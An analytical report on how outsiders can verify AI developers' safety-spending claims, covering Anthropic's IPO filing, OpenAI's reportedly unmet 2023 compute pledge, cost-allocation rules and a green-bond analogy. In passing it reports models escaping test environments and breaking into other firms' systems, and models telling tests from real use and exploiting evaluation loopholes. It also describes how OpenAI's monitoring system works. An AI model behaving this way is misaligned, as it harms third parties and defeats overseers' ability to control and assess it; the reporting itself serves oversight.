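# Checking what AI developers say they spend on safety, and the conflicts of reviewers they pay

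## What developers claim about safety spending and what outsiders can see

AI developers' safety spending covers research into making systems do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and protection of the models against theft. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, discuss this work publicly. A safety-spending claim is a developer's public statement about the money, computing power ("compute") or staff it gives to making AI safe. Legislators may consider such claims when they decide whether to regulate, and job applicants and investors may consider them too. Hardly any of these people can look inside the company to check whether a claim is true.

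Developers' claims about safety spending matter partly because few rules bind the companies. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. A company can publish a framework without putting resources behind it. Its own records should show whether it has committed those resources, but it is hard to get that information out in a form that outsiders have reason to believe.

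### Four kinds of claim

The most familiar claim about safety spending is a share of compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised safety work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and no leading developer appears to have made a comparable public promise in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent figure is much cruder because it combines safety research with all the work that makes the models more capable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

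A developer can also give a dollar figure. Anthropic's IPO prospectus mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This work is related to safety, but a study of the labour market does nothing to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. Anyone adding up Anthropic's safety spending would have to decide whether to count the $200 million.

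To assess a claim about safety headcount, outsiders need the number of safety staff and the total number of employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), but press coverage of the prospectus gives no figure for safety staff. Headcount is also becoming less informative. Anthropic told investors that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and at a company that works this way, a small team with plenty of compute may get more done than a large team with little.

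The largest recent promise is a one-off fund. In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business, the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that controls the company) committed $25 billion to two purposes. The first is health and curing diseases, including datasets and funding for scientists. The second is "AI resilience", by which the foundation means practical technical protection against the risks of AI, similar to the security industry that grew up around the internet. The foundation did not say in the announcement how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. It could keep its promise while giving nearly everything to medicine, so the full $25 billion cannot be counted as a safety pledge. The commitment also comes from the foundation rather than the company, and it does not show how much OpenAI spends on safety from its own budget.

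### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Private companies in the United States need not publish their accounts, which are the obvious place to check claims about safety spending. OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 became public only through the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a post on the investment blog capefearadvisors, relays the reported figures of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. That breakdown identifies who received the money but gives little indication of what it was for.

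Anthropic has disclosed much more. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. According to the cover page, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not quantify any of those interests. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that the term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the 318 pages, along with a warning that Anthropic cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

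There are figures for Anthropic's three main costs: cost of revenue, the expense of running Claude for paying customers; research and development (R&D), mostly compute for training, research and internal use; and sales and marketing. All three include compute, which Tom's Hardware separated out as follows.

| US$ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
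| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The outlet calculated the last row by subtracting the cost of serving customers and the most that free access could have cost from the total. The remainder includes training new models, experiments to improve them, safety research and employees' everyday use of Claude. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The press coverage gives no separate figure for safety. The prospectus could include one elsewhere, but readers cannot calculate safety's share from the numbers above.

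Anthropic's later amendments to the filing add detail about compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first, dated 2 November, which extended the accounts to the end of September. Compute and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion in operating expenses over nine months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Subtracting the first-half compute and infrastructure figure leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous six months. Rijo notes that these interim statements are unaudited, so the most recent figures have had less outside scrutiny than the annual ones.

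Large, distinct items other than compute do appear separately. The $8.06 billion operating loss for 2025 included $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz lawsuit, one of the key figures listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Anthropic's donation-matching programme cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of operating expenses according to CNN Chile. Some of those gifts may go to AI safety organisations, but a reader would need to know which causes received the money to count them as safety spending.

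Disclosure rules explain much of the pattern. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that a table of Anthropic's contractual obligations stayed blank through the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing. Anthropic filled in most of the missing financial information only in the amendment of 2 November. SEC staff can press a company about such a gap because investors need to know what it owes. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November the disclosed total of purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure. US accounting rules require companies to report a total for R&D but have no category for safety. The SEC also does not vouch for what companies file, and the cover page carries the standard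 notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

A prospectus may also play down safety spending. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was understating its willingness to accept real costs for safety in order to sound like a normal company. That is one reader's judgement of tone, but the incentive is plausible, since investors want to hear that costs are under control, even if people worried about AI would rather hear that the company spares no expense on safety.

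### The proposal for a floor of one third

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors circulated a paper that *Science* published the following year as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". They called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. To show how far practice fell short, they cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. The comparison is loose because publications are a poor guide to budgets and companies leave much of their research unpublished.

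No leading developer appears to have adopted such a floor. OpenAI's 20% promise came some months before the proposal and applied to compute for one research programme.

One third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion in the table would be about $2 billion for six months, not counting salaries. A weakness of the proposal is that the parties would have to agree on the budget before they could take a third of it. For example, the internal-use figure includes employees' use of Claude to draft emails, which few people would call AI research. A developer that left such items out of the total could meet the floor with less money.

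### Whether spending is the right thing to check

If a developer published a reliable figure for its safety spending, readers could learn whether the company had kept a promise and how it ranks safety against other uses of the same scarce resource. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so it cannot sell the computing time it uses for safety experiments. Readers could not tell from the figure whether the company's systems are safe, because a billion dollars can go into research that fails or tests that miss a critical fault, while a cheap fix can sometimes remove a serious danger.

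A sceptic may object that spending is the wrong thing to verify. The public cares whether a model will help somebody build a weapon or escape its operators' control, and a budget is only indirect evidence of either. A developer under pressure to meet a spending target could also relabel existing product work as safety work and report an increase without changing anything, because much of the research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product.

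Spending figures also leave out what developers give up when they hold back for safety. The Indian Express (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models had entered outside systems without authorisation. Developers mainly lose time through such decisions, and lost time isn't recorded as spending. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Stricter enforcement would reduce that revenue, and the loss would appear as lower sales rather than as safety spending. On a comparison of safety budgets, a developer that shelved a dangerous model and spent nothing further would look worse than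 one that released the model and kept a large safety department.

The point about restraint seems right, and it should rule out ranking developers by safety budget alone. The rest of the objection assumes that somebody can measure outcomes well, which is doubtful at present. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. People who cannot fully trust test results have more reason to ask how much effort went into the safety work. That effort leaves records, such as payrolls, invoices and logs of computing jobs, which an accountant can examine years before anyone knows how the systems turned out.

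A developer's promise to spend a certain amount on safety is also worth checking because the developer may gain recruits, goodwill or lighter regulation by making it. Finding out whether the developer kept the promise does not require a theory of what makes AI safe. Developers could still relabel other work as safety work, though this would be easier to catch if the pledge defined safety work tightly. Verifying spending therefore tests a developer's honesty and priorities, and should be done alongside testing its systems.

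### A model from the bond market

Investors have faced a similar problem with green bonds, which are loans they make to a company or government that promises to spend the money on environmental projects. They cannot follow the money themselves, so the market has settled on three steps to reassure them. The borrower makes a labelled pledge, a promise that a stated sum or share of resources will go only to purposes named in advance. It then publishes an allocation report, a periodic account of how much went to each eligible item and how much remains unspent. An external reviewer, an outside body that gives an opinion on a pledge, a report or a company's practices, reviews one or more of these documents. An AI developer could follow the same steps with compute, money or staff time.

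The borrower in a green bond may spend the money raised only on listed kinds of project. Anthropic's share sale has no such restriction. The company intends to use its net proceeds for general corporate purposes, including computing infrastructure and hiring, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026). Observer puts Anthropic's expected receipts from the offering and a concurrent private placement at $84.6 billion after fees. Under the stated use, Anthropic could spend a large part of the money on safety or hardly any.

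One limit of earmarking is fungibility. Even if a borrower follows the rule exactly, the earmarked money can free other money for other uses, so total spending on the named purpose may not rise. The part of the reported spending that would not have happened without the pledge is called its additionality. If a developer already planned to spend $500 million on safety, it could pledge that same $500 million and account honestly for every dollar, and the additionality would be zero.

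Outside opinions also differ in weight. A second-party opinion is a reviewer's published view, usually commissioned by the borrower, on whether a labelled financing plan meets a standard. Assurance is an independent practitioner's formal conclusion on whether a reported statement is free of material error. "Limited" assurance involves less testing than "reasonable" assurance. A second-party opinion or assurance would concern the pledge or the spending report, whereas a frontier AI audit examines a developer's systems and safety practices.

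Under a developer-pays model, which bond markets call "issuer-pays", the reviewed company chooses and pays the reviewer. This allows opinion shopping, in which the company seeks several reviewers' views and hires or publishes only the most favourable. Ending these payments would not make reviewers agree, because providers that rate the same company on nominally the same quality can reach different results even when it pays none of them. This disagreement is called rating divergence.

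## What a spending pledge must define

An external reviewer can check a labelled pledge only against the terms the developer wrote down. People still disagree about whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise of compute for safety research, largely because OpenAI left several terms undefined.

### The promise of July 2023

The promise comes from *Introducing Superalignment*, an OpenAI blog post of 5 July 2023 by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Sutskever and Leike were to lead a new "Superalignment" team to study how to align superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one and run it on vast amounts of compute, so compute was the resource their plan needed most.

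OpenAI stated the commitment twice in the post, in different terms. Near the top, just after introducing the team, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it committed the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its main bet in basic research, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The opening suggests that the team would get the compute, while the later passage allows OpenAI to give some of it to anyone working on the problem. OpenAI also described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation.

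Readers at the time summarised the promise in ways that imply very different amounts of compute. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", but gave no date. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). If a company keeps buying compute, 20% of what it had on a given day soon becomes much less than 20% of what it currently has.

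### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The article relied on about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

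According to Kahn's sources, the team drew its compute from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget rounds could ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. One source said OpenAI had never clearly told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

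In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in the New Yorker, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its actual share was between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. Leike raised the problem with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

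The 1 to 2% figure therefore rests on accounts from unnamed people, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the allocation records that would confirm or refute it. Because the team was small, Fortune and the New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people, so their sources should not be counted as ten independent witnesses. Leike, the main named source, wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and he told the New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". His statements support the claim of a shortage but do not include a percentage.

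Fortune and the New Yorker also measured against different totals. Fortune's sources compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, whereas the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, which may have grown since then. If OpenAI's compute had doubled, 1 to 2% of the new total would equal 2 to 4% of the old one. By either measure, the team received far less than a fifth.

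### OpenAI's account

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. After the resignations, it said it had folded the team's researchers into its broader research arm, Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. According to Kahn, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman answered Leike in a joint post. They wanted safety work to focus more on testing the models OpenAI was then developing and less on theories about how to make future ones safe.

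In a letter dated 22 July, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its promise to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked it to describe the steps it was taking if so, or to give the actual percentage if not. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Because the senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could say yes without giving one.

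In the same letter, OpenAI said it had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. The next day, Altman posted a similar statement, which NDTV reproduced, promising at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI also denied to the New Yorker that it had kept the better chips for work that made money.

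OpenAI's claim about the recipient is reasonable, because the 2023 post did mention many teams. Its claim about the purpose is weaker. In 2023 it promised compute for aligning superintelligence and distinguished that work from the safety of current models, but a year later it described the commitment as one to AI safety in general. Under the broader description, OpenAI could count work it had been doing anyway. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", which makes his version sound more generous than the original if it is read as 20% of all OpenAI's compute.

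### How a fixed amount shrinks as a share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and set aside 20 of them for safety. If total capacity then grew fivefold to 500 units, the same 20 units would be 20/500, or 4%. In general, the current share equals the promised share divided by the growth in the total:

current share = 20% × (compute at the baseline date / compute now)

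Capacity that grows by about 50% a year increases fivefold in four years. The table shows the share over that period if the pledge means 20 units every year, and if it means 5.

| Years after the pledge | Total capacity (units) | 20 units as a share | 5 units as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 150 | 13% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 224 | 9% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 334 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 500 | 4% | 1% |

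Setting aside 20 units of compute for all four years provides 80 unit-years, while setting aside 5 units provides 20 unit-years. Either is a defensible reading of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", although the first gives safety researchers four times as much as the second. If safety's compute had grown as fast as the company's total, researchers would have had 100 units by the end of the four years.

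These differences affect whether anyone can say that OpenAI broke its promise. If the team was due 20 units from the start, an allocation of 1 to 2% is clearly a breach. If it was due 5 units a year, the allocation still looks like a shortfall, but this isn't certain, because 2% of a total that had more than doubled could come close to 5% of the original. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, it could have given the team 1% in 2024 and still had until July 2027 to catch up. The reporting gives good reason to think the team received much less than its members had been led to expect, but it cannot establish that OpenAI broke the literal terms, because they allow almost any schedule before the deadline.

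### The terms a checkable pledge needs

A pledge of a share is a promise about a fraction:

share = eligible resources / total resources

A developer has to define both parts of the fraction, and the dispute over OpenAI's promise suggests several other terms. The table's last column gives one possible wording for each.

| Term | OpenAI's post of July 2023 | A version that a reviewer could check |
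| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible resources | Compute for "superintelligence alignment" | A published list of the work that counts and the work that does not |
| Total resources | Compute "secured to date" | All compute used for R&D, taken from the same records as the eligible part |
| Unit | Not stated | Chip-hours adjusted for speed, or dollars at one internal price |
| Recipient | A new team, with others expected to contribute | Named teams or project codes, with a rule for reorganisations |
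| Period | Four years | A minimum for every year |
| Baseline date | The day of the post, with no quantity disclosed | A dated quantity, or a statement that the total is updated yearly |
| Consequence of a miss | Not stated | Publication of the shortfall, which is added to next year's minimum |

The unit matters because an old chip does less computation in an hour than a new one. If a safety team gets 20% of a developer's chip-hours, all on chips one third as fast as the rest, it performs only about 7.7% of the company's computation (20 × 1/3, divided by that amount plus 80). If the New Yorker's source was right about the oldest cluster, a count of chip-hours would have overstated safety's share of OpenAI's computation. Dollars are a better measure, provided that the developer charges every team the same price for the same chip. Otherwise, a developer could raise the safety share without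 changing who used what, by billing its safety team at the market rate and its product teams at cost.

"Secured" is another unclear word. A developer could use it to describe chips running in a data centre, chips on order, and capacity that a cloud company has contracted to deliver in two years. Compute that a team has used is easier to verify, since each job leaves a log. But a team may be unable to use its whole allocation immediately. Twenty-five researchers starting a new programme might need months to prepare enough experiments to use a fifth of a large company's chips. A fair pledge would therefore record the amount offered, the amount used, and any requests that managers refused. In OpenAI's case, the reported refusals suggest that a lack of demand was not what limited the team's use of compute.

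OpenAI's preference for a company-wide recipient has some merit. Safety researchers may do more good working beside the people who build the models than in a separate department, and a pledge tied to one team could discourage a sensible merger. But it is much easier to track compute given to one team than to identify which work is safety-related across fifty teams. A developer that wants the flexibility can list the successor teams after each reorganisation and publish the old and new totals side by side for a year, so outsiders can see whether the figure jumped because of the change.

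Annual minimums would have exposed a shortfall at OpenAI while the team still existed. A developer that expected to build up slowly could promise 5% in the first year and 10% in the second. If the pledge is only a percentage, though, a developer that halves its total R&D can double its safety share without doing any more safety work. To prevent this, it could promise a fixed quantity or a percentage, whichever is larger.

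OpenAI's post set no penalty for falling short. The people who objected could resign or talk to journalists, and the senators could write a letter. A promise to publish any shortfall is milder than a fine, but it requires the developer to calculate the figure and have somebody senior approve it. A stronger pledge would require the developer to give the unspent money to an outside research fund.

A developer might object that this much detail would make pledges too rigid or deter companies from making them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to change substantially, and a list of eligible projects drawn up that summer would look dated by now. To avoid this rigidity, the developer could be allowed to amend the list if it announces the change beforehand and recalculates earlier years on the new basis. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because a company that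 would sign a vague promise may refuse a precise one, and some of the vague promises would have led to real spending. But a promise that helps a company retain staff and reassure senators is valuable to it, so it seems reasonable to ask for definitions in return.

### Which work counts as safety

Even if a pledge defined every other term, the developer and its critics would still have to agree on what counts as safety work, because much of that work also improves the product.

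Alignment research has the strongest claim to be called safety work, but even it has commercial uses. In 2023 OpenAI named reinforcement learning from human feedback as a current alignment technique. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model less likely to insult users or help with crimes, and also makes it a product that customers will pay for.

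Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for instance, break into a well-defended computer network. Developers need the results to decide which safeguards to apply, but a high score may also interest customers who want to find weaknesses in their own networks. Security work keeps thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards, though any company with valuable trade secrets would pay for much of it anyway. Post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, mixes safety and commercial work the most. The same training run can teach a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent and to format a spreadsheet neatly.

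The choice of categories can change the safety share tenfold. The ledger below is for an invented developer with a $10 billion R&D budget. The final column gives the safety share if the developer counts that row and every row above it.

| Category | Spending (US$ million) | Running total (US$ million) | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | 200 | 200 | 2% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 150 | 350 | 3.5% |
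| Monitoring | 400 | 750 | 7.5% |
| Security | 350 | 1,100 | 11% |
| Post-training | 900 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Other work | 8,000 | 10,000 | not counted |

This developer could report 2% or 20% without falsifying any entry. It could keep a promise to spend 20% on "safety" by counting all its post-training, which adds 9 percentage points, but it would fall $1.8 billion short of a promise to spend 20% on alignment research. Two developers with identical budgets could report very different shares if one used the narrow definition and the other the broad one. Even under the broadest definition, this developer spends well below the one-third minimum that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed.

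Shrinking the total also raises the safety share. If the developer takes $3 billion of employees' everyday model use out of R&D, the total falls to $7 billion and the share rises from 11% to 15.7%, although safety spending has not changed. A pledge therefore has to specify what the total excludes as carefully as what the safety budget includes.

Publishing the rows would be more useful than arguing over one correct definition. Readers could leave out security if they consider it ordinary business, or add back some of post-training if they think it deserves partial credit. Outside reviewers would probably still disagree, because they define safety differently. Five broad categories reveal little about individual projects, though developers may object that a detailed ledger would show competitors where they are investing. The larger difficulty is that many costs do not clearly belong in one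 row.

### Rules for shared costs

Suppose the invented developer spends its $900 million post-training budget on a single programme that makes its models both safer and more useful. It could use one of three rules to decide how much of that to count as safety spending.

Under a main-purpose rule, the developer assigns the whole cost to whichever aim dominates. If post-training is mainly for the product, none of its cost counts as safety spending and the total safety share stays at 11%, but if it is mainly for safety, the share rises to 20%. The rule is simple and needs little data, but a small change in emphasis can reclassify $900 million. A manager can exploit it by rewriting a project's description, or by combining a mostly commercial project with a slightly larger safety project so that both count as safety. The developer can limit this by classifying projects before they start and in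 small units, since one experiment is harder to disguise than a whole department.

An incremental-cost rule counts only what the safety part adds to a programme's cost. If the programme would have cost $780 million without its safety data and checks, the developer counts $120 million and reports 12.2%. This comes closest to what many people mean by spending on safety, because it leaves out what the company would have paid for the product alone. (The $120 million need not be additional, since the developer might have spent it without any pledge.) But nobody runs the cheaper version of the programme, so the developer has to estimate its cost, and it can enlarge the safety share by assuming a product so bare that no customer would buy it. The rule can also undercount safety spending, because it leaves out shared costs. If the product and the safety work both need the same $300 million cluster,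 dropping the safety work would not save that money, so none of it counts.

A proportional split divides the cost by some measure of use. If 30% of the training examples concern safety, the developer counts $270 million as safety spending and reports 13.7%. This avoids having to count all of the cost or none of it, and it also divides the cost of the cluster. But the developer has to choose the measure. Safety might account for 30% of the examples, 10% of the chip-hours and 45% of the staff time, so the safety portion could range from $90 million to $405 million. If the developer may change its measure each year, it can always pick the one that gives the highest figure.

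No rule suits every category. Incremental cost seems the best default for post-training, where the product would exist anyway, while a main-purpose rule is adequate for a small alignment experiment that nobody would run for profit. Whichever rules a developer uses, it should name them in the pledge, keep them from year to year and make sure the parts of a shared cost add up to 100%. Otherwise two departments could each count the full cost of the same computing job, one as a capability test and the other as monitoring.

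### OpenAI's monitoring system

Monitoring is probably the hardest of these categories to classify, and OpenAI has given a figure for its cost. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI code and models. In August, the company found early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, which included a two-week pause in some training and a large expansion of monitoring.

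The system works in stages. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

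OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For Astra, it requires monitoring for all inference (running a model to produce output) that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies substantially by workload.

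This 20% and the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023 are percentages of different totals. The 2023 pledge was for a fifth of a stock of compute, whereas the new figure is the extra compute that monitoring adds to some of OpenAI's current work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the new figure into a share of that total.

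They can at least work out the possible range. Let m be monitored inference as a fraction of all the compute OpenAI would use without monitoring. The surcharge adds 0.2m, and the total grows by the same amount:

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2m / (1 + 0.2m)

With an overhead of 20%, monitoring a tenth of OpenAI's compute would take about 2% of the total, including the compute used for monitoring. Monitoring 30% would take 5.7%, and monitoring all of it would take 16.7%, so monitoring at this overhead could not by itself meet a pledge of 20% of total compute.

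Whether monitoring belongs in a safety budget depends partly on which version of OpenAI's promise one applies. The 2024 version refers to safety efforts across the entire company, which easily covers monitoring. The 2023 version refers to solving superintelligence alignment, which monitoring fits less well because it catches bad behaviour without removing the cause. In August 2026 OpenAI listed monitoring, alignment and security as separate safeguards. Altman made a similar distinction when he told a journalist, in remarks that thezvi quotes, that OpenAI had shifted compute to alignment research and also to the new monitoring systems. Roon thought monitoring was highly effective with today's models, but warned that it suffers outages and false alarms and that in the end only aligning the model would work.

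OpenAI also has a commercial reason to run the system. Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi also quotes, attributed OpenAI's pause in training to self-interest, because no company wants to train models that hack their way out of containers and expose it to lawsuits. The same reasoning applies to monitoring. OpenAI could hardly continue its most valuable research if its models kept breaking into other firms, so some of the overhead is a business cost. But the compute is expensive, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. A main-purpose rule would probably count the whole overhead as safety. An incremental rule would also count most of it, since the estimate already measures what monitoring adds to a run. It would exclude whatever monitoring OpenAI would have bought purely to protect its business.

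Counting the full overhead of monitoring would make comparisons between developers' safety budgets even less reliable, because the cost rises with the number of risky runs. If engineers halve the compute needed for the same monitoring, reported spending falls although nobody is less safe. A pledge to monitor certain runs would work better than a pledge to spend a certain amount on monitoring. A developer can pledge to monitor every run in which a model above a stated capability level uses tools, much as OpenAI's internal rule already requires. A reviewer can then compare the list of such runs with the monitoring logs without estimating costs.

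## Earmarked money and allocation reports

Green bond issuers have been defining eligible spending, and reporting on it afterwards, for more than a decade. An AI developer could adopt most of their procedure, and studies of the green bond market give some idea of where the procedure fails.

### How a green bond works

The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body whose members include banks, borrowers and asset managers, first published voluntary rules for green bonds in 2014. According to ICMA's *Taskforce on Official Standards and the Green Bond Principles* (2026), more than 97% of green bond issuance refers to the rules, and total issuance had passed $4 trillion by the end of 2025.

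Under ICMA's *Green Bond Principles* (2025), the borrower first names the kinds of project it will pay for. ICMA lists ten broad categories, such as renewable energy, clean transport and green buildings, and accepts others. Supporting costs such as R&D can also count. The borrower may also refinance projects it has already paid for. If it does, ICMA recommends that it estimate the share of the money that will go to refinancing and state how far back those projects may date.

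Next, the borrower explains to investors how it decides whether a project fits the categories. Once it has sold the bond, it moves the money to a separate account or tracks it in some other suitable way. It may track "an amount equal to" the proceeds, so it doesn't have to spend the same dollars investors sent. It reduces the unspent balance as it assigns money to projects, and it should tell investors where it will keep the rest.

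The borrower then publishes an allocation report every year until it has allocated all the money. The report should list the projects, with a short description of each, the amount it received and its expected environmental effect. If confidentiality, competition or a large number of projects makes this impractical, ICMA lets the borrower group them, for instance by giving the percentage that went to each category. ICMA also recommends an outside review before the sale and another of the allocations afterwards, but requires neither.

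Hunt (2024) describes in *Green Bond Reporting* how Ford, which spends heavily on developing products, accounted for $2.5 billion it borrowed through a bond in November 2021. By the end of August 2022, Ford had assigned $1.8 billion to specific electric vehicles and $370 million to development work shared between models, leaving about $330 million unassigned. Some of the money had gone to vehicles that Ford had not yet unveiled, so it could not describe them in detail. An AI developer reporting on safety work for an unreleased model would have the same difficulty.

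### What the EU makes compulsory

In 2023 the European Union created a stricter label, the European Green Bond, through Regulation 2023/2631. The label is optional, but borrowers that use it must follow binding rules, and national authorities supervise them. The table compares the two sets of rules, using ICMA's account of both.

| Step | ICMA's principles | European Green Bond |
| --- | --- | --- |
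| Eligible uses | Broad, indicative categories | Activities that meet the EU Taxonomy, a legal classification of sustainable activities |
| Before the sale | Outside review recommended | Published factsheet and a reviewer's positive opinion |
| Allocation report | Yearly until full allocation, in any format | Yearly, on a set template, within 270 days of the period's end |
| Review of that report | Recommended, with no deadline | Required after full allocation, or yearly if the borrower manages a changing portfolio |
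| Corrected report | No specific rule | New outside review |
| Reviewer | Any outside party | A firm registered with the European Securities and Markets Authority |

After allocating all the money, borrowers using the EU label must also report on its environmental effects, but an outside review of that report is optional.

Nearly 40 issuers had used the European label by June 2026, which is a small number for a market of this size. This fits the worry that companies willing to make a loose promise will avoid a strict one. However, the label is new and limits spending to activities in the EU Taxonomy, so the reporting rules may not be the reason other borrowers stayed away.

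### How well borrowers report afterwards

The broadest evidence on reporting comes from the Climate Bonds Initiative's *Post-issuance reporting in the green bond market 2021* (2021). The Initiative, a non-profit that promotes the green bond market and certifies some of its bonds, looked for public reports on 694 bonds, worth $212 billion, that 408 issuers had sold worldwide between November 2017 and March 2019. Of these issuers, 77% had reported how they used the proceeds, and they accounted for 88% of the money. Larger issuers were more likely to report. Fewer issuers, 59%, reported environmental effects.

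The Initiative also compared the reports with what issuers had said they would publish. About 70% of issuers published what they had promised, and the rest published less or more. The Initiative concluded that greenwashing was rare, partly because almost all the missing reports appeared later. That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows, because a late report shows that the issuer eventually accounted for the money, but checking whether the account is right requires examining the projects.

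Hunt looked more closely at a narrower group, all 155 dollar-denominated green bonds that US companies and other corporate issuers sold between June 2019 and May 2022, worth $91.3 billion. His team collected reports from the Bloomberg data service and the web, and recorded whether an outside firm had given assurance on each report and whether the borrower named individual projects or only categories such as "wind power generation".

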